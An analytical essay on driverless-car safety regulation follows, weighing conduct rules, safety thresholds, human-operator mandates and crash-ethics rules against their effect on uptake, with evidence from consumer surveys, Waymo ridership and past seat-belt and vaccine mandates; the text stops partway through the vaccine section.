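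Suppose a child steps out from between parked cars, nine metres ahead of a moving car. If the car brakes at once, it can just stop in time from 25 mph, but from 30 mph it hits the child at about 16 mph. Driving at the lower speed adds a few seconds on each street. Programmers make this trade-off for every trip when they choose the car's speed, whether or not they think of it as an ethical decision.

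The German commission's Rule 5 is a general conduct rule calling for defensive, anticipatory driving that poses as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. American rules tend to address particular failures. In July 2026, for example, Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, which would set national standards to stop driverless cars from getting in the way of emergency crews (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

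California has already enforced this kind of rule, by barring Waymo from its freeways in November. According to Paoletto, the state cited "recurring incursions" into construction zones, which had continued despite corrective measures. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in the state.

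To estimate the gain from a conduct rule, the analyst can read the crash reports, mark those in which the car broke the rule, and then judge whether each crash would still have happened, perhaps at a lower speed, if the car had complied. If a fifth of deaths involve a breach and compliance would have prevented half of them, the rule gain is 10%, as in the earlier example. A careful company may already comply almost fully, and the gain would then be much lower.

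To estimate the benefit of the freeway order, the analyst should multiply the expected number of construction-zone incursions by the chance that an incursion kills somebody. Counting past injuries would put the benefit at zero, because Waymo says that nobody was hurt in the construction-zone incidents. Three harmless incursions are far too few to estimate the chance of a death, so the best available substitute is the record of human drivers who enter closed work zones. The analyst should also include in *a* deaths caused by blocked ambulances, which crash counts miss too.

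Conduct rules can also cause crashes. A car that keeps to the limit while other drivers speed, or that brakes for every pedestrian near the kerb, may be hit from behind more often. Rear-end collisions already make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, so the analyst should subtract the harm from any that the rule would add from its estimated benefit.

### Performance thresholds

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall, which gives officials a reason to consider the deaths that a delay would cause. The act also has a conduct rule, under which a car travels "legally" only if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence.

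The principles are still in draft. The government published them for public comment on 17 June in *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, there are ten principles, and the consultation closed on 9 September. The government's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists the behaviour they cover, including anticipating hazards, obeying traffic rules and adapting to road conditions. BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

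The gain from a threshold depends on how dangerous the worst cars would be without it. Suppose the threshold is half the average human death rate. One company's cars drive 80% of driverless miles at a fifth of the human death rate, and a rival's cars drive the other 20% at four-fifths of the human rate. If human drivers would cause 100 deaths over the two companies' combined miles, each company's cars would cause 16.

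If the threshold makes the rival improve its cars until they just pass, the deaths they cause fall from 16 to 10. The total falls from 32 to 26, a rule gain of 19%. If the rival's cars had already been as safe as the first company's, the threshold would have saved nobody. The German commission's Rule 2, which requires only that the cars cause less harm than human drivers, would not affect either company.

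If the rival withdraws its cars instead of improving them, the analyst should not count all 16 deaths as prevented, because most of the rival's passengers will still travel, many of them with human drivers.

A threshold can also be impossible to meet as written. Showing a fall in deaths takes roughly half a billion to two billion miles of driving, which no company can cover before its cars are allowed on the road. A regulator who wants proof in advance has to rely on injury data, simulations and inspections of how the company works. The rule gain then depends on how well those measures identify the cars that would go on to kill people.

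### Operator requirements

Several American cities and states have considered requiring a person in every robotaxi. Bloomberg Government's *Boston Weighs Curbs on Driverless Taxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025) describes a proposal to ban the cars until the city had studied their effect on drivers' jobs, and then to allow them only with a human safety operator who could intervene. Reason (2025) reports that, under the proposal, a committee with seats for several unions would advise the mayor on whether to allow the cars. Marginal Revolution's *Red Flags for Waymo in Boston* (2025) compares the proposal to Britain's Locomotives Act of 1865, which required a person carrying a red flag to walk at least 60 yards ahead of each vehicle.

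The Minneapolis ordinance went further. It would have required a licensed driver within immediate reach of the controls at all times, and Waymo called it "a de facto ban" (Hughes, 2026, *Minneapolis Proposes Requiring A Human Behind The Wheel In Waymos*). Companies would have had to pay these drivers at least the minimum wage (Rogelberg, 2026, *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos*). The mayor vetoed the ordinance, and the council's 7–5 vote failed to override the veto (CBS News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*).

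A stricter proposal, the New York State Senate's *Take the Wheel Act*, would ban automated vehicles for hire unless a human driver sits behind the wheel, "engaged in the task of driving". The bill is with the senate's transportation committee. Taken literally, it requires the human to drive rather than supervise a driverless car, so there would be no driverless miles left on which to measure a rule gain.

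Other states are deciding whether to allow the cars at all. *Waymo cars map Chicago while AV bill stalls* (Shepherd, 2026) reports that an Illinois bill for a driverless pilot programme had stalled by November 2026. In California, by contrast, the utilities commission allowed Waymo in August 2026 to expand its driverless service from six counties to 18, according to *Robotaxis Make Headway in California* (R Street Institute, 2026), an opinion piece in favour of the cars.

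An operator prevents a death only by noticing a mistake the car has missed and correcting it in time. An operator could plausibly do this when the mistake is slow. Hughes mentions Waymos blocking emergency crews, passing stopped school buses and driving through the middle of a police stop, and an alert person could have prevented many of these. An operator is much less likely to react in time when a pedestrian steps out a second before impact. People also lose concentration when a machine does nearly all the work. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had an operator in the driver's seat.

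The operator is also one more person who can be hurt. Nearly half of the driverless Waymos in the insurance institute's crash sample were empty, and under this rule each would have had somebody inside. Operators may also override the car when it is right. Because the operator's effects work in opposite directions, the rule gain could be positive or negative. Companies often test with operators before removing them, so a regulator could compare crash rates with and without them if the roads and software were similar.

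### Grounds other than the number of deaths

Saving lives is not the main reason for some of these rules. Hughes judges that protecting drivers' jobs was the main motive in Minneapolis, although supporters also cited safety. Luis Sepulveda, who sponsors the New York bill, told an interviewer for Reason that he could not support something that would put more than 100,000 people out of work almost overnight. An analyst should report and test this as a claim about livelihoods, and should not count it as a safety benefit just because the rule puts a human in the car.

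Crash-priority rules also have moral grounds, such as equal treatment, that don't depend on how many lives they save. A ban on choosing victims by age or gender reflects the principle that every life counts equally, and it causes few extra deaths because cars rarely face such a choice. The same principle has much wider consequences for detection, because a car that is worse at detecting some groups of pedestrians puts them at greater risk on every trip, even though nobody intended this.

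Another ground is that nobody may use one person as a means of saving others. The German commission drew on a constitutional court's ruling, in a case about hijacked aircraft, that sacrificing innocent people reduces them to mere instruments. But the commission also considered an argument for minimising deaths. Nobody knows before a crash who the victims will be, so if a program lowers everyone's risk equally, even the person it later kills had reason to want it. The members could not agree on how far this argument applies, and the commission refused to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several.

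The argument for minimising deaths is good when people share the risks and benefits equally. It is weaker for a pedestrian who never rides in a driverless car. That person may bear extra risk so that passengers can be safer, which is unfair even if total deaths fall. Under Rule 9, those who create the risks of travel therefore "must not sacrifice non-involved parties". *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), a set of recommendations by a European Commission expert group, also lists fairness alongside road safety in its subtitle.

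A ban on sacrifice can increase deaths. Under such a ban, a car with three passengers and no brakes may not swerve onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian, even if all three passengers will otherwise die. But this situation is about as rare as the one in which a passenger might be sacrificed. If forced choices are rare, a duty to sacrifice would save very few more lives than a ban. Unless one of these rules changes how many people use the cars, the choice between them has to rest almost entirely on moral grounds.

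The analyst should report these grounds next to the count of lives, without converting them into lives. For each one, the analyst should state whom the rule is meant to protect, whether it does, and how many deaths it prevents or causes, with a range and a breakdown by passengers, pedestrians, cyclists and people in other cars. An entry might read, "This rule stops cars from choosing victims by age. We expect it to change total deaths by less than one a year." If supporters regard the ground as an absolute limit, the analyst should record that and still tell whoever decides how many deaths the limit would prevent or cause.

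## Estimating how far the mandate would reduce uptake

On the rough figures above, a utilitarian crash rule would save one life every eight years in a country where driverless cars cause 250 deaths a year. A rule that saves so few lives does more harm than good if it keeps even a small number of people in human-driven cars. The analyst therefore needs to estimate the uptake loss, which is the proportion by which the mandate would reduce uptake.

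Nobody has yet observed both figures for a rule on crash settings, so nearly all the evidence comes from surveys. These surveys show that many people dislike the idea of a car that might sacrifice them, but they don't reliably predict how many would avoid driverless cars for that reason.

### The surveys behind the argument

Between June and November 2015, Bonnefon and colleagues ran six online surveys with a total of 1,928 Americans. They recruited participants on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and gave each 25 cents.

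| Survey | Respondents | What the researchers asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | The same, with between one and 100 pedestrians | 23% approved when it would save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, imagining a family member aboard? | Median of 50 for the self-protective car and 19 for the utilitarian one |
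| 4 | 267 | Divide 100 points among several crash programs | A car that kills its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for other people's cars and 33 for the respondent's own |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law enforce such sacrifices? | Average agreement was below the midpoint in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a driverless car with and without such a law? | Median of 59 without the law and 21 with it |

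Only the sixth survey bears directly on how a mandate would affect sales. The 59 and 21 are median ratings of how likely people were to buy, on a 100-point scale, not percentages of people who would buy. If only people who rate a car at 90 or more buy one, the median could fall from 59 to 21 while the number of buyers fell by a tenth or by nine-tenths, because the median doesn't show how many people are near the top of the scale. Bonnefon and colleagues called the gap huge in statistical terms, but they also warned that such attitudes may not last.

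In the third survey, even the self-protective car scored only 50, so many respondents had little enthusiasm for any driverless car. A mandate cannot deter people who would not have bought one anyway.

### Surveys in Britain, Japan and China

Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues (2022), in *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, surveyed 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan. The "utility paradox" is their name for the problem that Bonnefon and colleagues raised. The researchers asked people to imagine that in ten years driverless cars would cost the same as ordinary ones and be safer. Before mentioning crash settings, they asked respondents to rate how likely they were to buy one, from 1 to 7. They then described three settings and asked how likely people would be to buy a driverless car if every driverless car had the same one.

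| Average likelihood of buying (1 to 7) | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| No setting mentioned | 5.13 | 5.66 |
| Every car saves the most lives | 4.14 | 4.17 |
| Every car saves its occupants | 4.13 | 4.12 |
| Every car saves pedestrians | 3.58 | 4.77 |

The share of British respondents who were likely to buy fell from 74% to 47% if every car saved its occupants. In Japan, it fell from 82% to 60% if every car saved pedestrians, the most popular setting there. If respondents do as they say, uptake would fall by 36% in Britain and 27% in Japan. Because these figures are based on numbers of people, they are closer to what an analyst needs than the American medians.

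Takaguchi and colleagues conclude that uptake would be highest if buyers could choose the setting, but they did not ask how likely people would be to buy on those terms, and their baseline question did not specify a setting. Their data do allow a rough estimate. About 77% of the British respondents and 79% of the Japanese were willing to buy under at least one of the three mandates. If all of them would also buy when free to choose, uptake would be close to the baseline in both countries. That is one reason to consider owner choice as an alternative to a mandate.

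The order of the questions may have exaggerated the losses. Before respondents rated the mandates, they read about crashes in which a driverless car's programming determines who dies, and that alone may have put some of them off driverless cars. The British ratings support this suspicion, because they fell by a full point even when the mandate favoured the buyer by protecting the car's occupants. Comparing two mandates is fairer than comparing either with the baseline, because respondents rated both after reading about the dilemma. On that comparison, a mandate to save the most lives deterred British buyers no more than a mandate to protect the occupants.

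The researchers also asked people to choose between pairs of cars with different settings and prices. On average, British respondents would have wanted a discount of about £3,170, and Japanese respondents about £6,470, to accept a car that saves its occupants instead of one that saves the most lives. This is the opposite of the American result, but 65 of the 186 British respondents and 105 of the 346 Japanese still preferred the car that saves its occupants.

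Morita and Managi (2020), in *Autonomous vehicles*, found that Japanese consumers, like Americans, tended not to want the "moral" car. Liu and Liu (2021), in *Selfish or Utilitarian Automated Vehicles?*, surveyed 580 people in China, who were more willing to use a self-protective car than a utilitarian one and would pay more for it. Both studies found that weak demand for self-driving cars in general was a larger obstacle. Morita and Managi estimated that Japanese consumers would not pay enough extra for self-driving systems to give the cars a meaningful share of the market. Liu and Liu's respondents had little intention of adopting either kind of car, and the researchers suggest that this general reluctance is a more pressing problem than rare dilemmas.

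In another Chinese survey, *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas* (2023), 44% of 460 people said they would buy a utilitarian car and 42% a car that protects its owner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 77% said they would buy a "hybrid" that puts its owner ahead of pedestrians and saves the larger group when only pedestrians are in danger. The hybrid and the owner-protecting car do the same thing whenever the owner's life is at stake, so self-interest can't explain why the hybrid was so much more popular. Respondents may have liked how it treats pedestrians, or just the way the researchers described it.

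### How the wording changes the answer

Bonnefon and colleagues asked people to imagine themselves inside the car. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025), which gave their third survey to AI models, describes a scenario in which twenty pedestrians appear ahead on a bridge, and the car can either kill them or plunge into the river, drowning "you and your family member". People reading this are unlikely to think first of the times they will be pedestrians.

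Martin, Kusev and van Schaik, in *Autonomous Vehicles*, tested whether this viewpoint produced the American result. They ran three experiments with 300 people each. Some participants read that they were the sole passenger in a car heading for ten pedestrians, while others read that they could be either the passenger or one of the pedestrians. In the first two experiments, everyone then divided £50,000 between a utilitarian car, which would swerve and kill its passenger, and one that would stay on course. When the scenario was about themselves, people who saw only the passenger's side put about £10,000 less into the utilitarian car than into the other in the first experiment, and £6,000 less in the second. Those who saw both sides put about £30,000 and £28,000 more into the utilitarian car. The third experiment asked how willing people were to buy and ride in each car, and seeing both sides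 again reversed the preference, even with a family member in the scenario.

Such a large reversal shows that answers to a single wording are weak evidence. A utilitarian mandate could still deter some people, because participants had to spend the whole £50,000 on the two driverless cars. They could not refuse both and keep driving, which is the response that matters for uptake. The second wording also doesn't separate supporting the rule from buying the car. Thinking as a pedestrian gives people a good reason to support the rule but, because they can free-ride, not to buy the car.

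Other changes of wording have similar effects. When Takaguchi and colleagues asked people to imagine a young relative who would often be a passenger, the share of British respondents choosing the occupant-saving car rose from 23% to 57%. When the relative would often be a pedestrian, the share choosing the pedestrian-saving car rose from 23% to 50%. Tolmeijer and colleagues found that viewpoint had no effect on what people thought the car should do, perhaps because they used still pictures, but that the presentation of safety figures did matter. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average stated likelihood of using a driverless car was 0.43 after people read about its crashes, and 0.69 after they read about its benefits and how its crashes compared with those of human drivers, although the cars performed about equally well in all the descriptions. The difference in stated likelihood is as large as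 many effects researchers have attributed to crash settings.

### What a passenger would lose

None of these surveys included a figure for how much a utilitarian setting would add to respondents' total risk, but it can be calculated from the earlier estimate of how often forced choices occur. In the imagined country, utilitarian cars would kill one passenger every eight years to save two pedestrians. If half of the 250 people who die each year on driverless miles are passengers in the driverless cars, 1,000 passengers die over eight years. The utilitarian setting would raise that to 1,001, increasing a passenger's risk of dying by 0.1%.

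Suppose somebody refuses the car for this reason and drives instead. Human driving is twice as deadly in this example, so the same journeys would kill about 2,000 occupants over eight years. By refusing, the person avoids a risk equal to one death but takes on a risk equal to 1,000. Even if forced choices were 100 times as common, they would take on ten times as much risk as they avoided. With a safety gain of 80%, like the one estimated for Waymo on city streets, refusing the car would add even more risk.

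A well-informed buyer who cared only about survival would therefore accept the utilitarian car if the alternative was to drive. Real buyers may not reason this way. Takaguchi and colleagues told respondents that driverless cars would prevent more than 90% of accidents, and willingness to buy still fell when they described the mandates. They did not say how rare the dilemmas would be, but doing so might not have changed the answers. Gill (2021), in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, cites research on *probability neglect*, the tendency to judge a frightening event by how bad it would be and largely ignore how likely it is.

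Gill asked 1,006 Americans to divide 100 points among ten problems facing driverless cars, according to how important it was to solve each one before they would adopt the cars. The dilemma of choosing between passenger and pedestrian came first, with 13.8 points, followed by bad weather with 12.1 and recognising objects with 11.4. The dilemma also came first in a second study, which asked 672 Canadian students about risk instead of importance. It was the only one of the ten problems for which people who gave more points were less inclined to buy a driverless car.

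This is the best evidence that the dilemma could affect sales out of proportion to its frequency. But Gill first explained all the problems to respondents and made them answer questions about each. The study therefore measures how much people care about the dilemma just after reading about it, and most people choosing a car or a taxi won't have just read about it. The dilemma's lead was also not large, given that an even split would have given each problem ten points. And some people who already disliked driverless cars may have chosen the dilemma because it gave them a respectable reason for their dislike.

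### From answers to purchases

People often say they would pay more for something than they really would, a difference economists call *hypothetical bias*. Schmidt and Bijmolt combined 77 studies of this bias in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* and found that it was greater for more expensive products and when the same people valued several versions of a product. Both conditions apply to the sixth American survey, in which each respondent rated a driverless car with and without the law.

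The bias only sometimes distorts the estimated loss of uptake. Suppose that 60% of people say they would buy a driverless car without a rule and 40% say they would buy one with it. If half of each group would really buy, uptake falls from 30% to 20%, a loss of one-third, which matches the survey. But the people who change their answer may differ from the rest. If none of them would really have bought a car, uptake stays at 30%. If all of them would have, it falls from 30% to 10%, a loss of two-thirds. The survey answers are the same in each case, so an analyst can tell the cases apart only by finding out which respondents were serious about buying.

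Refusals can be hypothetical too. Someone gives up nothing by telling a researcher that they would never ride in a car that might sacrifice its passenger, and they may not think about that possibility when offered a cheap ride home in the rain.

Carmakers' behavior is also weak evidence about demand. *All things equal*, an interview study of driverless-car experts, mentions an announcement by Mercedes-Benz that its cars would put their occupants first, and presumes that the motive was commercial. Gill describes a carmaker that made a similar statement and quickly denied it. If the company thought the promise would sell cars, it evidently also feared that the promise would hurt its reputation.

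### Hiring a ride instead of buying a car

Almost all the surveys ask about buying, but most people who travel in a driverless car today hire it for one trip. A buyer pays thousands of pounds and has to trust the car for years, with the family aboard, while a robotaxi passenger spends a few pounds and a few minutes and can go back to ordinary taxis the next day. Tolmeijer and colleagues also cite research in which people thought better of driverless cars after using them. The passenger doesn't choose the crash setting and may never learn what it is. This suggests that a rule on crash settings would deter fewer riders than buyers.

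Some evidence points the other way. *完全自动驾驶车辆事故的责任归属*, a study of how people assign responsibility for driverless-car accidents, found that participants in China and South Korea held robotaxi passengers more responsible for harm than passengers in conventional taxis. Participants expected robotaxi passengers to foresee the possible consequences of using such a car, though they did not think these passengers had more control. A passenger who shares that view might prefer a car with a setting they could defend after an accident, so a utilitarian rule could attract them.

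Companies also have more influence over uptake when people hire vehicles rather than buy them. A fleet operator decides which cities to serve and how many cars to run, so a costly rule can reduce uptake even if it deters no passengers. The proposal to require a human driver in every Minneapolis robotaxi would have reduced uptake this way if Waymo was right to call it a de facto ban. A consumer survey would have missed this effect. For a hired service, the analyst should estimate both the rides that passengers would refuse and the rides that companies would no longer offer, without counting any ride twice.

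### What people do when the cars arrive

Waymo's paid robotaxi rides grew from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, according to 中财网's *Waymo开放青少年Robotaxi服务 家庭用户成增长关键* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Tens of thousands of people signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa before Waymo began opening its service there in September, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Waymo also offers its most frequent riders a monthly subscription at $29.99, according to *Waymo launches a $29.99/month subscription for its most frequent robotaxi riders* (Popa, 2026).

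These figures are observed behaviour, and they show that many people will ride in a driverless car without first settling who it would save in a crash. But these riders are a small and probably unusual group. Half a million rides a week, at about four miles each, make up roughly 0.003% of the miles Americans drive. Gill notes that early adopters of a new product are much less averse to risk than the mainstream consumers who come later, so a rule that did not deter today's riders might still deter others.

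Growth alone also doesn't show the effect of a rule, so the analyst needs to see what happens when a rule or restriction changes. The closest example is Waymo's withdrawal from freeways in the spring and summer of 2026. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) tracks the company's rides through that period using data from the state's utilities commission.

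| Period in 2026 | Waymo rides per week in California |
|---|---|
| April (peak) | 330,400 |
| June | about 315,000 |
| July and August | about 288,000 |
| September | about 357,000 |

Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months and began to return at the end of July. Rides in July and August were about 13% below the April peak, then recovered strongly in September. The pause may explain much of the dip, as Hubbard suggests, but summer travel habits may also have contributed, and there is no similar service without a pause for comparison. The pause also made some journeys slower or impossible, whereas a crash setting would leave the service unchanged. If the pause reduced Waymo's rides by at most 13%, a setting that passengers never notice would probably reduce them by less, at least until a sacrifice made the news. California's freeway ban in November will be another test.

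The estimated change in uptake also depends on the measure used. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's rides in California fell by 3% while its total mileage rose by 18%. Most of the difference came from driving without a rider, which made up 47.9% of its miles by the third quarter. Rides also got longer, from an average of 3.93 miles to 4.25, so the distance passengers travelled rose by about 5%. Passenger miles are the best measure here, because they show how much human driving the service could have replaced.

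Ridership data do not record why people ride or refuse, and research on their reasons mostly surveys the general public. Liao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Top-down norms and psychological empowerment*, asked 412 people in China about their acceptance of driverless cars. Acceptance depended most on whether people felt that the technology would make them more capable, leave them in control and bring them tangible benefits. This had about twice the effect of feeling that they understood the technology, and about three times that of their emotional response to it. The researchers also cite earlier work in which price, unclear liability and poorly regulated driving ethics put people off. The last suggests that some ethics rules could increase uptake.

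In the Chinese survey that tested the hybrid car, 45 people rejected all the settings on offer. Eighteen of them were reluctant to buy any driverless car. Eleven wanted engineers to avoid the dilemma, for example by making the cars drive more slowly or fail less often, and another 11 wanted a solution in which nobody is sacrificed. It would be better to survey people in cities where robotaxis already run, including those who tried one and stopped, and ask for their reasons before mentioning crash dilemmas.

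### Signs of a poor estimate

Given evidence this weak, an analyst should try a range of values instead of choosing one. For privately owned cars, losses from zero to about a half would cover most of what the surveys suggest. For hired rides, a rule that changes only the crash setting probably belongs near the bottom of that range. An estimate from somebody else deserves suspicion if it has any of these faults:

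- **It converts ratings into buyers.** A fall of 60% in an average rating is not a fall of 60% in sales.
- **The baseline is a different question.** People should rate the car with and without the rule after reading the same description of the dilemma.
- **Respondents could not say no.** If they had to choose one of two driverless cars, their answers show which they prefer and not whether they would keep driving.
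- **The question describes a certain death and leaves out the odds.** Respondents should see the passenger's total risk in each car and in the car they drive now.
- **It relies on one wording or one country.** British and Japanese respondents favoured different settings, and small changes of viewpoint moved both groups.
- **It blames the rule for every lost customer.** Price, a recent crash or a shortage of cars may have kept people away in any case.
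- **It has no time scale.** A rule that delays half of all purchases by a year costs far fewer lives than one that prevents them for good, though a survey taken in the first month could not tell the two apart.

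## Comparing the estimate with seat belt and vaccine mandates

Surveys can measure how many people object to a rule, but not how many would give up a safer technology because of it. Seat belt and vaccine rules provide some evidence, because many people objected to them and researchers recorded what happened next. Mandates to use a product need to be considered separately from mandates about the product itself. Those requiring people to use seat belts or vaccines usually raised uptake despite fierce opposition. Product mandates, the kind that would govern how driverless cars behave, did worse in the few recorded cases.

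### The ignition interlock

American cars had seat belts by the early 1970s, but most drivers didn't wear them. From January 1972, NHTSA required new cars to have either passive restraints, such as air bags, which work without any action by the occupant, or a buzzer and light that came on if someone in the front seat was unbelted. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) reports that nearly all carmakers chose the buzzer. Drivers soon learned to silence it by tying a knot in the belt or fastening it behind them.

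NHTSA then issued a stronger rule, which required every car of the 1974 model year to have an *ignition interlock* from 15 August 1973. The interlock stopped the engine from starting unless the driver was seated and had either latched the belt or pulled it out by more than four inches. This was a product mandate because it regulated the car, though it aimed to change what drivers did.

The ignition interlock raised belt use at first. Observers in and around six cities found that 59% of people driving 1974 cars wore belts, compared with 28% in 1973 cars, which had only the buzzer. In NHTSA's own count in 19 cities, the figures were 67% and 28%. But the gain shrank as owners disconnected the interlock or found ways around it.

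NHTSA had some warning of this. The one study it paid for beforehand used rental cars. Drivers wore belts on 23% of trips in ordinary cars, about 50% in cars with a buzzer and 56% in cars with an interlock, so the interlock added little. A third of the drivers said they would disconnect the system if it were in their own car. An earlier study of privately owned cars had found that the buzzer made no detectable difference to belt use, probably in part because people tamper more readily with their own cars than with a rental. Ownership may matter for crash settings too, because a private owner might pay somebody to change one, while a robotaxi passenger can't.

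Congress received more letters complaining about the seat belt interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when President Nixon had the Watergate prosecutor dismissed. NHTSA attributed some of the opposition to low belt use at the time. Only 11% to 14% of Americans wore belts, according to the Marist Poll, though counts from the period vary by place and method. The interlock therefore forced a new habit on most people.

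By November 1974, the House of Representatives had overwhelmingly passed a ban on interlocks (Automotive Fleet, *Air Bag Or Bag Of Wind?*, 1974). The law that followed barred NHTSA from requiring either the interlock or a continuous buzzer. It also let owners disable the interlocks they already had and gave Congress 60 days to veto any future air bag standard, according to Jalopnik's *There Was Once A Time When Consumers Fought To Make Their Cars Less Safe*.

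NHTSA resorted to a warning light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. It tested them in rental cars at Phoenix airport, where 13.1% of drivers with the new reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers with no reminder. Thirty years later, the 1974 law still prevented the agency from requiring anything better. The National Academies estimated that American belt use was then 75%, while use in Canada, Australia and several northern European countries was 90% to 95%.

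The interlock never reduced belt use while it was in force, but the backlash later ruled out milder devices that might also have worked. An analyst who measured uptake only in the first year would have called the rule a success. For any unpopular product mandate, the estimate should therefore include the chance that a legislature repeals it and limits what the regulator can require. Interlocks remained unpopular in a more recent insurance institute survey, in which more than 80% of people favoured stronger belt reminders but only 32% favoured an ignition interlock, according to The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds*.

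### Belt laws

In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic crash protection to compulsory belt use by two to one. In 1984, the transport secretary, Elizabeth Dole, ordered carmakers to phase in automatic protection from the 1987 model year, but the government might drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed belt laws by April 1989. Carmakers lobbied hard for the laws because they preferred a use mandate on drivers to a product mandate on themselves. The states missed the target, so the requirement stayed, and by 1992 state belt laws covered 93% of Americans.

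Belt use rose quickly. For *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), Cohen and Einav collected figures on front-seat occupants across the country.

| State | Law took effect | Belt use before | Belt use just after | Belt use in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | December 1984 | 16% | 52% | 75% |
| Hawaii | December 1985 | 33% | 73% | 81% |
| California | January 1986 | 26% | 45% | 89% |
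| Idaho | July 1986 | 24% | 27% | 57% |
| Maine | December 1995 | 50% | 50% | 61% |
| Average of states with data | | 31% | 48% | 65% |

Belt use did not fall in any state with figures from both before and just after its law. But the laws did not cause the whole rise in belt use, because wearing a belt was becoming more common anyway. In New Hampshire, which had no belt law for adults, 56% of people wore belts in 1998.

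States passed their seat belt laws in different years, so Cohen and Einav compared changes in belt use in states that had just passed a law with changes in other states. Laws with *secondary enforcement*, which let police fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for another offence, raised belt use by about 11 percentage points. Laws with *primary enforcement*, which let police stop a car for the missing belt alone, raised it by about 22 points. The size of the fine made no significant difference.

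Opponents of seat belt laws argued that an unbelted driver endangers nobody else, and that police would use the laws as a pretext to stop black drivers. Massachusetts, Nebraska, North Dakota and Oregon repealed their laws and then reinstated them within about two years. Belt use dropped sharply after each repeal and rose again as soon as the law returned. Elsewhere, many people ignored the law, and on average fewer than half wore belts soon after it took effect. Such disobedience limits how much a use mandate can raise uptake, but it doesn't reduce uptake below its level before the mandate.

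### Whether belted drivers take more risks

In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who feel safer drive less carefully, a response now known as *risk compensation*. If so, seat belts could save people in cars but lead to more deaths outside them, and a belt law might even raise total deaths.

Cohen and Einav tested whether belted drivers are more careless by looking at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom belts don't protect. If they are, more of these people should die. In a simple comparison, states with higher belt use had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars. This appears to support Peltzman, but the reason may be that people are more likely to buckle up where driving is dangerous.

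To get round this problem, the researchers used only the changes in belt use within each state that came from belt laws. The timing of these laws depended mostly on politics rather than on recent road deaths. They found that a 1% increase in belt use cut deaths among car occupants by about 0.13% and had no significant effect on deaths outside cars. Each additional percentage point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year. Raising national use from 68% to 90% would save between 1,500 and 3,000 lives a year, far fewer than the government's estimate of 5,536.

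In one version of the analysis, deaths outside cars were about 9% higher under primary enforcement laws. Cohen and Einav could not explain this increase, and it disappeared when they changed the form of the equation. Even if the increase were real, it would not outweigh the reduction in deaths inside cars. About 5,000 people outside cars and 35,000 people inside them died each year, so the same analysis implies roughly 440 more deaths outside cars and 2,100 fewer inside if every state adopted primary enforcement.

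Later work supports the main finding. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, describes a 2023 reassessment by Anderson and colleagues that found primary belt laws reduced occupant deaths by 5% to 9%.

Risk compensation should be a small correction in most estimates. A driverless car's software, for example, drives the same way however safe its passengers feel. Pedestrians might become careless if they learn that the cars always stop for them, and the analyst should subtract any resulting deaths from the rule gain.

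### Whether the rules reduced car buying

Sales figures are a crude test, but they don't suggest that either kind of belt rule kept many people from buying cars. New car sales in the United States fell 22%, from about 11.4 million in 1973 to 8.9 million in 1974, when most new cars had the interlock. But the Arab oil embargo began in October 1973, just after the 1974 models went on sale, and a recession followed. Sales fell slightly again in 1975, to about 8.6 million, even though the interlock requirement was gone, so the interlock was probably not the main cause of the 1974 drop.

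A loss of a few per cent could still go unnoticed in these totals. Used-car prices would be better evidence. If buyers disliked the interlock enough to avoid it, late 1973 models should have held their value unusually well.

Buyers could disconnect the interlock, which was easier than going without a new car. A crash setting may be much harder to remove, in which case someone who strongly objects to it would have to accept it or keep their old car.

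Belt laws gave people no reason to postpone buying a car, because the laws applied to old cars as well as new ones. More than 20 states brought in belt laws between 1984 and 1986. New-car sales rose by about a million over the same period, although the growing economy probably explains the increase.

### COVID certificates

In 2021, many governments began to require a *COVID certificate* for entry to places such as restaurants, sports events and, in some countries, workplaces. Some governments accepted a recent negative test or proof of recovery instead of vaccination. The certificates were mild use mandates, since people could refuse the vaccine but lost access to those places.

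Karaivanov and colleagues (2022) studied the effect of vaccine mandates in Canada, France, Italy and Germany. Canadian provinces announced their mandates on different dates between early August and late September 2021, so the researchers could compare provinces that had announced one with those that had not yet. The University of Tokyo's *The mandate effect* (2022) quotes one of the researchers, Hitoshi Shigeoka, as surprised by how much the announcement alone raised vaccination, before anyone had to show a certificate.

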